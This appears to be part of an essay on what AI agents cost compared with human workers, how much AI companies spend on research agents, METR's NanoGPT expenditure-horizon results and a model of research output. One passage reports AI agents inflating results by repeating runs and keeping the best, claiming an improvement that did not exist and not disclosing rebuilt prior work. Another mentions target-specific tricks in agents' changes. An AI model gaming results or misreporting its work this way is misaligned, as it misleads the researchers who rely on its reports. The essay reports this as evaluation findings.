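Nobody has published METR-style cost ratios for the newest models. METR's tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. The last model it added to its list was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. Other tests show what the newer models cost per task, which allows a rough comparison with wages.

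In coding tests by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task at the highest reasoning setting. If the model's score of 62 means that 62% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $11, or less than six minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. The model is therefore cheaper than an engineer unless the typical task takes the engineer less than six minutes, which is unlikely for tests designed to challenge the best coding agents.

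Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used only a third as many tokens on the coding tests, where its cost per task was 15% higher. On a broader set of tests, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. Equally able models can therefore differ more than twofold in cost, and a company that buys the cheaper one will have a much lower cost ratio.

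The most expensive models seem to be getting more expensive. In June, the highest cost per task that Artificial Analysis reported was $3.25, for Claude Fable 5. In September, Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those dates, so harder or longer tasks may explain some of the increase.

For longer work, the best recent evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the agents have to break into, and the hardest that AISI has built. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and that its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones, an easier network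 that AISI built earlier. If Zero Energy also took an expert 20 hours, at $120 an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would cost 7% as much as the expert, and a smaller share if the expert took longer. The agents had an easier job than real attackers because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as an AI engineer that a company can hire for less than $6 an hour. If that price covers the work a person would do in an hour, it is less than 5% of the $120 wage. If it covers an hour of the agent's running time, the ratio should be lower still, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

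Inference that is cheap compared with wages can still be expensive for the company that supplies it. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a developer's analysis of models competing on real work, finds that the GPT-6.2 models reason much less than rival models on the same tasks. The developer thinks OpenAI tuned them to save money. OpenAI serves a huge number of requests, so it has a reason to use fewer tokens on each one even when the customer would pay for more.

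### Can higher spending only bring abilities forward?

The critic also argues from the low cost ratios that higher spending could make AI progress faster than METR's trend, but not slower. If agents reach METR's time horizons at 3% of the human cost, an employer willing to pay 30% or 100% can get at least the same abilities, and perhaps better ones, because the employer can always choose not to spend the extra money. Ord reached the opposite conclusion because he thought rising hourly costs had already produced part of the trend.

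How much ability a larger inference budget adds depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. Increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 points, and a much larger increase added about as little on a medical test. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems more consistently.

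*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that agents kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase eventually brought a smaller gain. At small budgets, several agents improved faster by continuing to work on a problem than by starting again and keeping the best attempt. They lost this advantage at larger budgets, so an employer with a lot of money to spend may do better to pay for fresh attempts than for one long one.

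The critic's conclusion is sound as a comparison with METR's trend if cost ratios stay low, but some new abilities may still be expensive when they first appear. The critic accepts that the first human-level AI may cost more than a person, and that high costs would slow its adoption in many areas, but expects cheap versions to follow soon. This is plausible because prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly. The Decoder reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cybersecurity performance of the best models from four months earlier at a fraction of the cost.

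The cost ratio would have to rise more than 30-fold from 3% before inference alone cost as much as the worker. So employers don't need an unusually valuable result to justify using agents for work they can already do reliably. The argument that high-value work can bear the cost is needed only for work near or beyond the agents' limits, where costs climb steeply and a larger budget may still not produce a result. For example, the hardest of the Erdős problems cost $44,000 or more for each one solved. Research projects that take a skilled person months may be another example, but METR's tasks are too short to show what they would cost.

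## How much do AI companies spend on AI for their own research?

In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes a November report by OpenAI. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, which is more than an ordinary engineer would cost at $120 an hour ($240,000) and less than a well-paid AI researcher would cost at $1,000 an hour ($2 million).

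### From almost nothing to $2,400 a day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the median researcher had used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. A few people used them much more. In February Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at the company, wrote about spending $10,000 to automate research with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), D'Oosterlinck explains that when he wants a quick experiment in an unfamiliar part of the code, Codex reads the relevant discussions on the company's chat system, fetches colleagues' experimental code and picks out the useful changes. It then writes up its notes, sets up the experiment and chooses many of the settings. By October the median researcher was using $10,000 worth of agents in a little over four days.

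By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top 10% (those above the 90th percentile) were each using more than $7,000. By the November report, top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The median quadrupled in two months, and heavy use roughly tripled if the $23,000 figure is also the 90th percentile.

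Before the October figures came out, Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The estimate comes from fits with a breakpoint, a date at which the growth rate can change, so it describes the recent surge rather than the whole year. It held up well against the October figures, as two doublings from $600 in mid-August give $2,400 in mid-October.

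Some of this growth may reflect higher prices. Willison guesses that the summer jump came when researchers got early access to GPT-6 Astra, which costs more per token than its predecessor. But Astra cost only 15% more per task in Artificial Analysis's coding tests. If researchers' tasks are similar, switching to Astra would explain little of a fourfold rise, and most of it would have to come from researchers giving agents more or harder work.

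Monthly doubling cannot last long, since it would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year. Researchers' use can grow faster than that for a while if they take a larger share of the company's chips, but only until the company can't spare any more.

### Who counts as a researcher?

OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The median researcher's $600,000 should therefore be compared with the pay of a typical member of this large, mixed staff, not with that of the company's most famous scientists. Many of the staff probably earn much less.

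The median also understates the average, because a small group accounts for much of the use. Suppose the heaviest tenth each use $23,000 a day, the next four tenths $2,400 and the rest nothing. The average is then $3,260 a day, or $815,000 a year. The real average must be higher if $23,000 is the 90th percentile, and could be much higher if a few people use far more. OpenAI's data also miss some use, because its researchers' tools change quickly.

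### What does it cost OpenAI?

To run its own agents, OpenAI pays for chips, bought or rented, and for the power and buildings they need. If its margin is like Patel's estimate for Anthropic, that comes to less than a fifth of the list price. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent two thirds of it, $4 billion, on inference. This higher share overstates the cost of the tokens that customers paid for, because the $4 billion also covers people who use ChatGPT for free.

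The table applies both ratios to the figures for agent use.

| Researcher | Per day at list price | Per year at list price | Per year at a fifth of list price | Per year at two thirds of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Heavy user, mid-August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $350,000 | $1.2 million |
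| Heavy user, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $1.15 million | $3.8 million |

By the lowest estimate, the median researcher's agents cost OpenAI about half as much as an ordinary engineer, and a heavy user's agents cost more than a million dollars a year.

OpenAI's opportunity cost may be higher than what it pays, depending on what the chips would otherwise be doing. If they would be idle, say in the middle of the night, agents cost little more than electricity. If customers are waiting and would pay the list price, every $2,400 of internal use costs $2,400 in lost sales. If the chips would otherwise run experiments, OpenAI loses whatever it would have learned from them, which has no market price and could be worth even more.

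Idle chips are probably rare at OpenAI. When it restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, researchers soon put most of the freed chips to other uses. The developer micjm claims that OpenAI tuned its GPT-6.2 models to save money on customers' requests, though OpenAI has not confirmed that this was the reason. If micjm is right, OpenAI was cutting spending on customers' requests in the same autumn that its researchers' use of AI was multiplying. It would then seem to value an extra token of research more than an extra token for at least some of its customers, as we would expect if the high-value reply is right.

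### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, up from less than one before June. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

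The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents ran, not how much work a person would have needed to do, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as three extra researchers for each human one. An agent might watch a training run for eight hours and raise the alarm once, while a person who checked the run every hour would have spent perhaps 20 minutes on it. Monitoring is one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August, so cases like this could make up a good deal of the total. Five agents might also try to fix the same bug in five different ways, and the researcher would keep only one fix. Agents also need supervision, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

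Running time can also understate output, because agents often work several times faster than people. If an agent writes in one hour what would take an engineer five hours, it has done most of a day's work but adds only an eighth of an agent-workday to the count.

OpenAI's spending and its agents' running time can be used to estimate roughly what it pays for AI work. Spending averages at least $3,260 a day over 5.7 agent-workdays, or at least $71 for each hour that an agent runs. If agents work five times as fast as people and none of their work is wasted, work that would take a person an hour costs about $14, or 12% of what an engineer costs. If three quarters of the agents' work is useless, that rises to $57, still less than half of what an engineer costs.

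These figures all use list prices, so OpenAI's running costs are lower. But the $71 is a minimum, the speed is a guess, and the running time may not include every helper agent that another agent starts, so the hourly cost could be well above $57. It would have to double again before the agents cost as much as engineers.

OpenAI's bill of $600,000 per researcher probably buys a very large amount of AI work at less than an engineer's rate, so it doesn't prove that AI companies will pay far more than an ordinary wage for AI research. At that rate, a company could spend this much without placing an unusually high value on research, as long as it had enough useful work to give the AI.

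OpenAI is paying for agents to do the work of engineers and support staff. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of what the agents wrote in January, and it had grown by August. Technical help and monitoring had also grown, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. One team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments because fewer people came. OpenAI has not yet had to decide what it would pay for an artificial researcher with better judgement than its own staff.

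### Spending at other companies

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Most of the chips behind that figure train models or serve customers, so it is only an upper limit on what Anthropic spends on agents for its own work. Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index weights tasks by the time they would take a person, and depends partly on Claude's own ratings. If it is roughly right, Anthropic's use of agents grew very fast this year, but the index doesn't measure what that use cost.

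Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia who leads a team of AI researchers, has said that computing power costs the team far more than its employees do. This supports the general claim that companies will spend more on computing for research than on salaries. It is weaker evidence about AI workers, because an AI research team also needs chips to train and test its models, and spent heavily on them long before agents could do any of the work. Testing the premise would require knowing how much of the team's computing goes to agents.

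Anthropic's budget helps to show how affordable OpenAI's level of use is. Consider a hypothetical company that spends $40 billion a year on computing and has 3,000 researchers, each using agents worth $815,000 a year at list price. At a fifth of the list price, the agents would cost about $490 million a year, a little over 1% of the budget. At two thirds, they would cost $1.6 billion, or 4%. Few executives would hesitate to spend either amount if the agents were useful at all. But if use kept doubling every month, after six more months even the lower figure would grow to nearly 80% of the budget. Long before then, the company would have to choose between running agents, serving customers and running experiments. That choice would reveal much more about how much it values research agents than its spending in 2026 does.

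### Do the researchers think it is worth it?

An extra run costs an OpenAI researcher almost nothing personally, so researchers will use agents whenever the agents might help, even if the result is worth less than the computing cost. Their usage is therefore a poor guide to what they would pay. It is better evidence of what their managers are willing to spend, since the managers could have set tighter limits and evidently chose not to.

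OpenAI came closer to measuring value when it asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%.

On a team of ten, that means losing four people so that the other six can have agents. At the October median, the six would use $3.6 million of agents a year at list prices. The trade saves money if each of the four costs the company more than $900,000 a year. At a fifth of the list price, the threshold falls to $180,000, and an ordinary engineer costs more than that. If the four are researchers who cost $2 million each, they cost $8 million together, and the agents would be worth buying even at more than twice their list price.

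By the researchers' account, OpenAI could pay much more than it does now. But the question was hypothetical, and they didn't actually have to give up four colleagues. A team can also manage without 40% of its people more easily for three months than for three years, because it can keep using the ideas and training those people have already provided. And if a shortage of chips is already delaying the team's experiments, losing four people slows it down less than their salaries would suggest. The researchers' answer would then partly reflect how little extra staff were adding, as well as how much the agents were adding.

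OpenAI also has reasons to spend on agents before their work pays for itself. It is one of many AI companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, as Fortune (2026) explains. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When its engineers hand work to agents, they test a product the company sells and find failures that help it improve the next model. A company with these aims might rationally pay $600,000 a year per researcher for agents that produced only $300,000 worth of research. That willingness to pay is enough to keep the agents running at the present scale, but whether they speed up research nearly as much as the bill has grown has to be measured separately.

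## Does more spending on AI agents buy more research progress?

The argument that high-value work can bear the cost of expensive inference assumes that AI companies' spending on agents produces research progress. In July 2026, METR tested this on one well-studied problem, speeding up the training of a small language model. The first $3,300 spent on the best agent produced as much progress as people would have made with the same money. Further spending, up to a total of $10,000, added very little.

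### The expenditure horizon

The $3,300 is the agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more per dollar than an AI agent on the same problem. To find it, METR draws one curve for the agent and one for people, each showing how much progress a given budget buys. The agent's budget covers the chips for its experiments as well as its inference. In most tests so far, the agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, while the human curve keeps climbing. The horizon is where they cross. In a later review of such measures, METR defines it as

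sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and people reach by spending x dollars, and sup means roughly "the largest value".

In 2024, METR gave seven machine-learning research tasks to AI agents and 61 human experts. All the agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time.

A company should usually switch from an agent to people before it reaches the horizon. Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent delivers the first 1% for $500 and then makes no further progress. The agent's horizon is $2,500, because people need that much to match its 1%. But the company should stop paying for the agent at $500 and spend the other $2,000 on people. As long as there are people to hire, the agent is worth only the $2,000 it saves on the first 1%.

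### What people achieve on NanoGPT

METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Every entry runs on the same eight Nvidia chips and has to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 successive records. The models are tiny compared with commercial ones, but some of the ideas carry over. Muon, a training method that came out of the contest, is now widely used.

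To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every recent record. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the result was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

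The human cost is probably higher than estimated, because the estimate leaves out about 500 more hours that one of the two contestants spent over the year thinking about the contest and discussing it with others. Spread over that contestant's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours per record. The six records took 24 hours each on average, so counting the extra time could double the human cost.

Surprisingly, a 1% gain took people about as much work later in the contest, when training lasted a minute and a half, as it had earlier, when training lasted three minutes.

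### What the agents achieved

METR started six models from the 78th record, set in March 2026. It gave each model 32 chips for experiments and let it spend up to $10,000 over five days. Agents often stop too early, so the software running them prompted them to keep going.

The two weakest models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains were noise. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many useless changes will find some that seem to speed up training. When METR repeated the measurements, the gains disappeared, so both models had a horizon of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final version about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

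The contest's maintainer reviewed the two agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of the process. The rejected changes included tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model first reached it. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for training other models.

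If only the acceptable changes count, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 about 0.5%. People would have charged roughly $2,250 and $1,250 for the same gains.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free inference would have saved only 10% to 30%. Experiments cost this much partly because the agents had chips available all the time and used them wastefully. METR expects that a better set-up would cut costs considerably, but doubts that it would make the final result much faster or change the horizons dramatically.

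The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, so METR recalculated them for a lower and a higher cost. Each horizon can also be converted into the agent's gain, because at that point the agent had made as much progress as people would have for the same money. If human progress costs $2,500 for each 1%, a horizon of $3,300 means the agent had gained 1.32%.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | Gain by then | GPT-5.5's horizon | Gain by then |
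|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 had gained 0.92% after $2,300 and only 0.94% after $9,400. People would have turned the extra $7,100 into a further gain of almost 3%. (The $14,400 for Opus 4.8 is more than its run's budget, so that figure must assume that its score would have stayed flat.)

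### Why a bigger budget does not get past a plateau

METR explains the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches clears them quickly and then gets no more apples, however long it works. A second copy of the agent doesn't double the harvest, because it can reach only the same branches.

The high-value reply is right that a very rich buyer would pay, but the payment would also buy hardly any progress. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training, so that a 1% speedup is worth $10 million. GPT-5.5's last 0.02% would be worth $200,000 to this company, which would gladly pay the $7,100 but would still gain only 0.02%. The company would hire people to find the next 1% for a few thousand dollars if they could, and if they couldn't, the agent wouldn't find it for $1 million either.

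More spending is a poor substitute for ability, even when it keeps producing small gains. Between $120 and $3,300, Opus 4.8 gained about a quarter of a percentage point each time its spending doubled. At that rate, ten more doublings would have added another 2.5 points and raised its spending to about $3.4 million, compared with the roughly $6,000 people would have charged.

Companies can partly avoid the plateau by giving agents more problems instead of spending more on each one, because a new problem still has easy improvements to find. The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day is less than Opus 4.8's horizon on NanoGPT alone, so a researcher who found one comparable problem a day could spend that much without passing the horizon. The amount a company could usefully spend would then depend on how many suitable problems it has. Many parts of its software have had far less attention than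 NanoGPT, where contestants had already set 78 records, some with the help of AI.

The experiment also compared agents working alone with people working alone. A person who leaves the tuning to an agent and concentrates on new ideas might do better than either. METR did not measure such teams, but says agents could still speed up human research dramatically even though they achieve little by themselves.

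### Research without a score to improve

NanoGPT suits agents unusually well because progress is measured by a single number and testing an idea takes less than two minutes. Much AI research starts with a vaguer problem and requires someone to think of a new method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

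Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. With the same training time, it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. A bigger budget makes this problem worse by allowing more repeats. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. An agent with ten times the money can therefore produce a more impressive false result, which a person then has to take time to check.

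Two newer models did better, but the test was easier for them because their training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 also started to build it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the human result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Agents evidently had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

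In July 2026 CRUX, a project based at Princeton, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished studies and asked the studies' own authors, who knew the research best, to judge the resulting papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the authors rejected them. The agents had managed all the engineering but failed at other essential parts of the research, and a second run with a different model and different software failed in the same ways. Two questions are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Still, their objections suggest that tests a computer can score may miss essential parts of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations contain only narrow tasks of the kind a computer can score, and so cannot be used to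 measure how close AI is to automating research.

### Success on OpenAI's own tasks

Agents do much better on the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

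The success rate also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Improving that code is one of the main ways to make inference cheaper, so agents are weakest at some of the work that would do most to lower costs.

These differences greatly affect what a company gets for its money. Suppose each attempt at a three-hour task costs $20, and an engineer spends half an hour ($60) checking it. If the company can simply repeat failed attempts, an accepted result costs $80 divided by the success rate. An engineer doing the task alone would cost $360.

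| Success rate | Cost of an accepted result | Saving compared with the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | $348 | $12 |
| 25% (code that runs models) | $320 | $40 |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | $174 | $186 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | $101 | $259 |

At these costs, an agent with the March success rate is barely worth using, while one with the October rate halves the cost of the work. This could help explain why OpenAI's use of agents grew so quickly once they improved.

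But the rise in success rates doesn't show that more spending produces more progress. OpenAI's researchers had better models in October than in March, and those models would probably have succeeded more often on the same budget. The mix of tasks may have changed too, as researchers learned what agents can do. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's earlier success charts, published in September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

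OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, those who ran any averaged more per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But they also had more chips by then, so agents may not have caused most of the increase. OpenAI thinks overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and the estimate extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times the one based on OpenAI's internal data. Some of this gap may arise because researchers who see an agent going slightly wrong often step in to save time. The task then no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have recovered.

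Other tests on real work support Naam's general point, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What researchers think they gain

AI companies also ask their staff how much more they get done with AI, and the answers are usually large. METR cites estimates of about fourfold, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and about twofold, from METR's own survey. Both organizations urge readers to treat the numbers with great caution.

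People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but the trial is still a good reason to doubt people's impressions of their own speed.

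Researchers can also overestimate how much more research they produce, even when they correctly estimate the time saved on each task. Suppose an agent makes ten charts that would have taken a researcher two hours each. The researcher might report saving 20 hours. But if they would have made only the two most useful charts without the agent, the saving is four hours plus whatever the other eight charts are worth.

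METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview, which was also small, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

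Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate research progress. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code to its software with Mythos. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that this does not mean research sped up eightfold. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on other work, and every project needs the two in the same proportion. If agents made the coding instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that an eightfold increase must mean either that code has replaced some of the other work, for example because researchers now test ideas they used to think through, or that much of the extra code adds little.

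### Is the plateau moving?

The point at which more spending stops helping depends on the model. On NanoGPT, spending $10,000 produced no improvement with GPT-5 and about a 1% improvement with GPT-5.5. METR suggests that new models tend to improve on older ones most at high spending, where they reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price. If so, a company with a large research budget gains more from a new model than a company that spends little on each task.

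The NanoGPT horizons only cover models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the evidence on newer models is less direct. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models are still improving exponentially on some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but they are weaker where the work requires judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a company that spent 100 times as much on such designs would mainly have more of them to read and reject.

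The strongest evidence so far that agents speed up research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview its staff, but before publication it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities have recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

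If the pace has doubled and AI caused more than half of the rise, progress without AI would be less than 1.5 times as fast as before. That is a much larger effect than the NanoGPT runs suggest. Both results can be right, because Anthropic has stronger models than those runs used, applies them to thousands of problems, and has skilled people to direct them. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

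The doubling itself is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz believes it but accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger if Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot test those.

Even if the doubling is real, we can't infer from it what Anthropic would get for another billion dollars of inference. Its agents became more capable and more numerous at the same time, and the company has not published what it spends on them. If most of the gain came from better models, a rival with an older model could not buy the same acceleration by running more copies.

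## Can AI companies afford both AI researchers and experiments?

An AI company runs its AI researchers on chips that could also test their ideas, train its next model or serve its customers. If each AI researcher needs a lot of inference, the company has to run fewer of them or take chips away from something else. Research then slows, even if the company is willing to pay the going price. This is a serious objection to the high-value reply, which depends on the assumption that a high cost won't delay a company that can bear it.

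### Splitting a research budget

Suppose a company's research output depends on AI labour, L, measured in worker-years, and on experiment compute, E, the computing power it uses to test ideas:

research output = L^a × E^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how strongly output depends on labour. If a is 0.3, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.3%, and 1% more experiment compute raises it by about 0.7%.

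The company has a research budget B of $10 billion. It gets the most output when an extra dollar would add the same amount whether spent on labour or experiments. With a at 0.3, this means spending $3 billion on labour and $7 billion on experiments. An extra $30 million then buys 1% more labour and adds 0.3% to output, while an extra $70 million buys 1% more experiments and adds 0.7%. Both add 0.1% for every $10 million, so the company can't gain by moving money from one to the other.

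This split doesn't depend on what an AI worker costs, because 1% more labour always costs 1% of the labour bill. At a price of c per worker-year, the company spends aB on labour and gets

L = aB / c

A company that spends $3 billion on AI researchers and $7 billion on experiments gets 3,000 worker-years of research at $1 million each, or 30,000 at $100,000 each. If research output scales with labor to the power of 0.3, output is 10^0.3, or about two, times as high at the lower price.

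The company is willing to pay $1 million for an AI researcher, but at that price it does research at half the speed it would if AI researchers were cheap. To catch up with a company that pays $100,000 per researcher, it would need a budget of $20 billion.

The high-value reply still holds, but more weakly, because a tenfold higher price only halves the pace of research. The slowdown also shrinks as the price falls. If the price drops steadily from $1 million to $100,000 over two years, the company loses about seven months of research compared with one that paid $100,000 from the start. Human researchers reduce the effect further. With 3,000 of them working alongside the AIs, total labour is 6,000 worker-years at the higher price and 33,000 at the lower one, and output differs by a factor of about 1.7.

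The result depends heavily on a. Multiplying the price by ten slows research by a factor of 1.3 if a is 0.1, but by 3.2 if a is 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows how to estimate such exponents from a company's accounts. If the company divides its budget well, the share it spends on each input equals that input's exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training AI models, which fits an exponent of about 0.3 for human labour. The exponent for AI labour could be lower, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs.

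### What if experiments can replace researchers?

The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to experiments, the company will use σ% more experiments per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

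Labour can replace experiments when a researcher thinks hard about which of ten ideas is worth testing and tests only that one. An agent that notices a failing training run in its first hour also saves chip time. But if even carefully chosen ideas need large tests, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

A more general formula allows for any elasticity:

research output = (s × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

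Here s sets the relative importance of labour, and the formula reduces to the earlier one as σ approaches 1. The table shows the formula's results for a company that starts by spending 30% of a fixed budget on AI labour and then adjusts to a new price.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the price of AI labour falls tenfold | Output after the price of AI labour rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
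| 0 (no substitution) | 1.4 times as high | 3.7 times lower |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | 2.7 times lower |
| 1 | 2.0 times as high | 2.0 times lower |
| 2 | 3.7 times as high | 1.4 times lower |
| 2.58 | 4.8 times as high | 1.2 times lower |

When substitution is hard, a price rise hurts more because the company can't do without its AI researchers. With no substitution at all, it ends up spending 81% of its budget on them. A price fall helps much less, because the company soon has more researchers than it has experiments for. Even free AI researchers would raise output only 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0, or twofold at 0.5.

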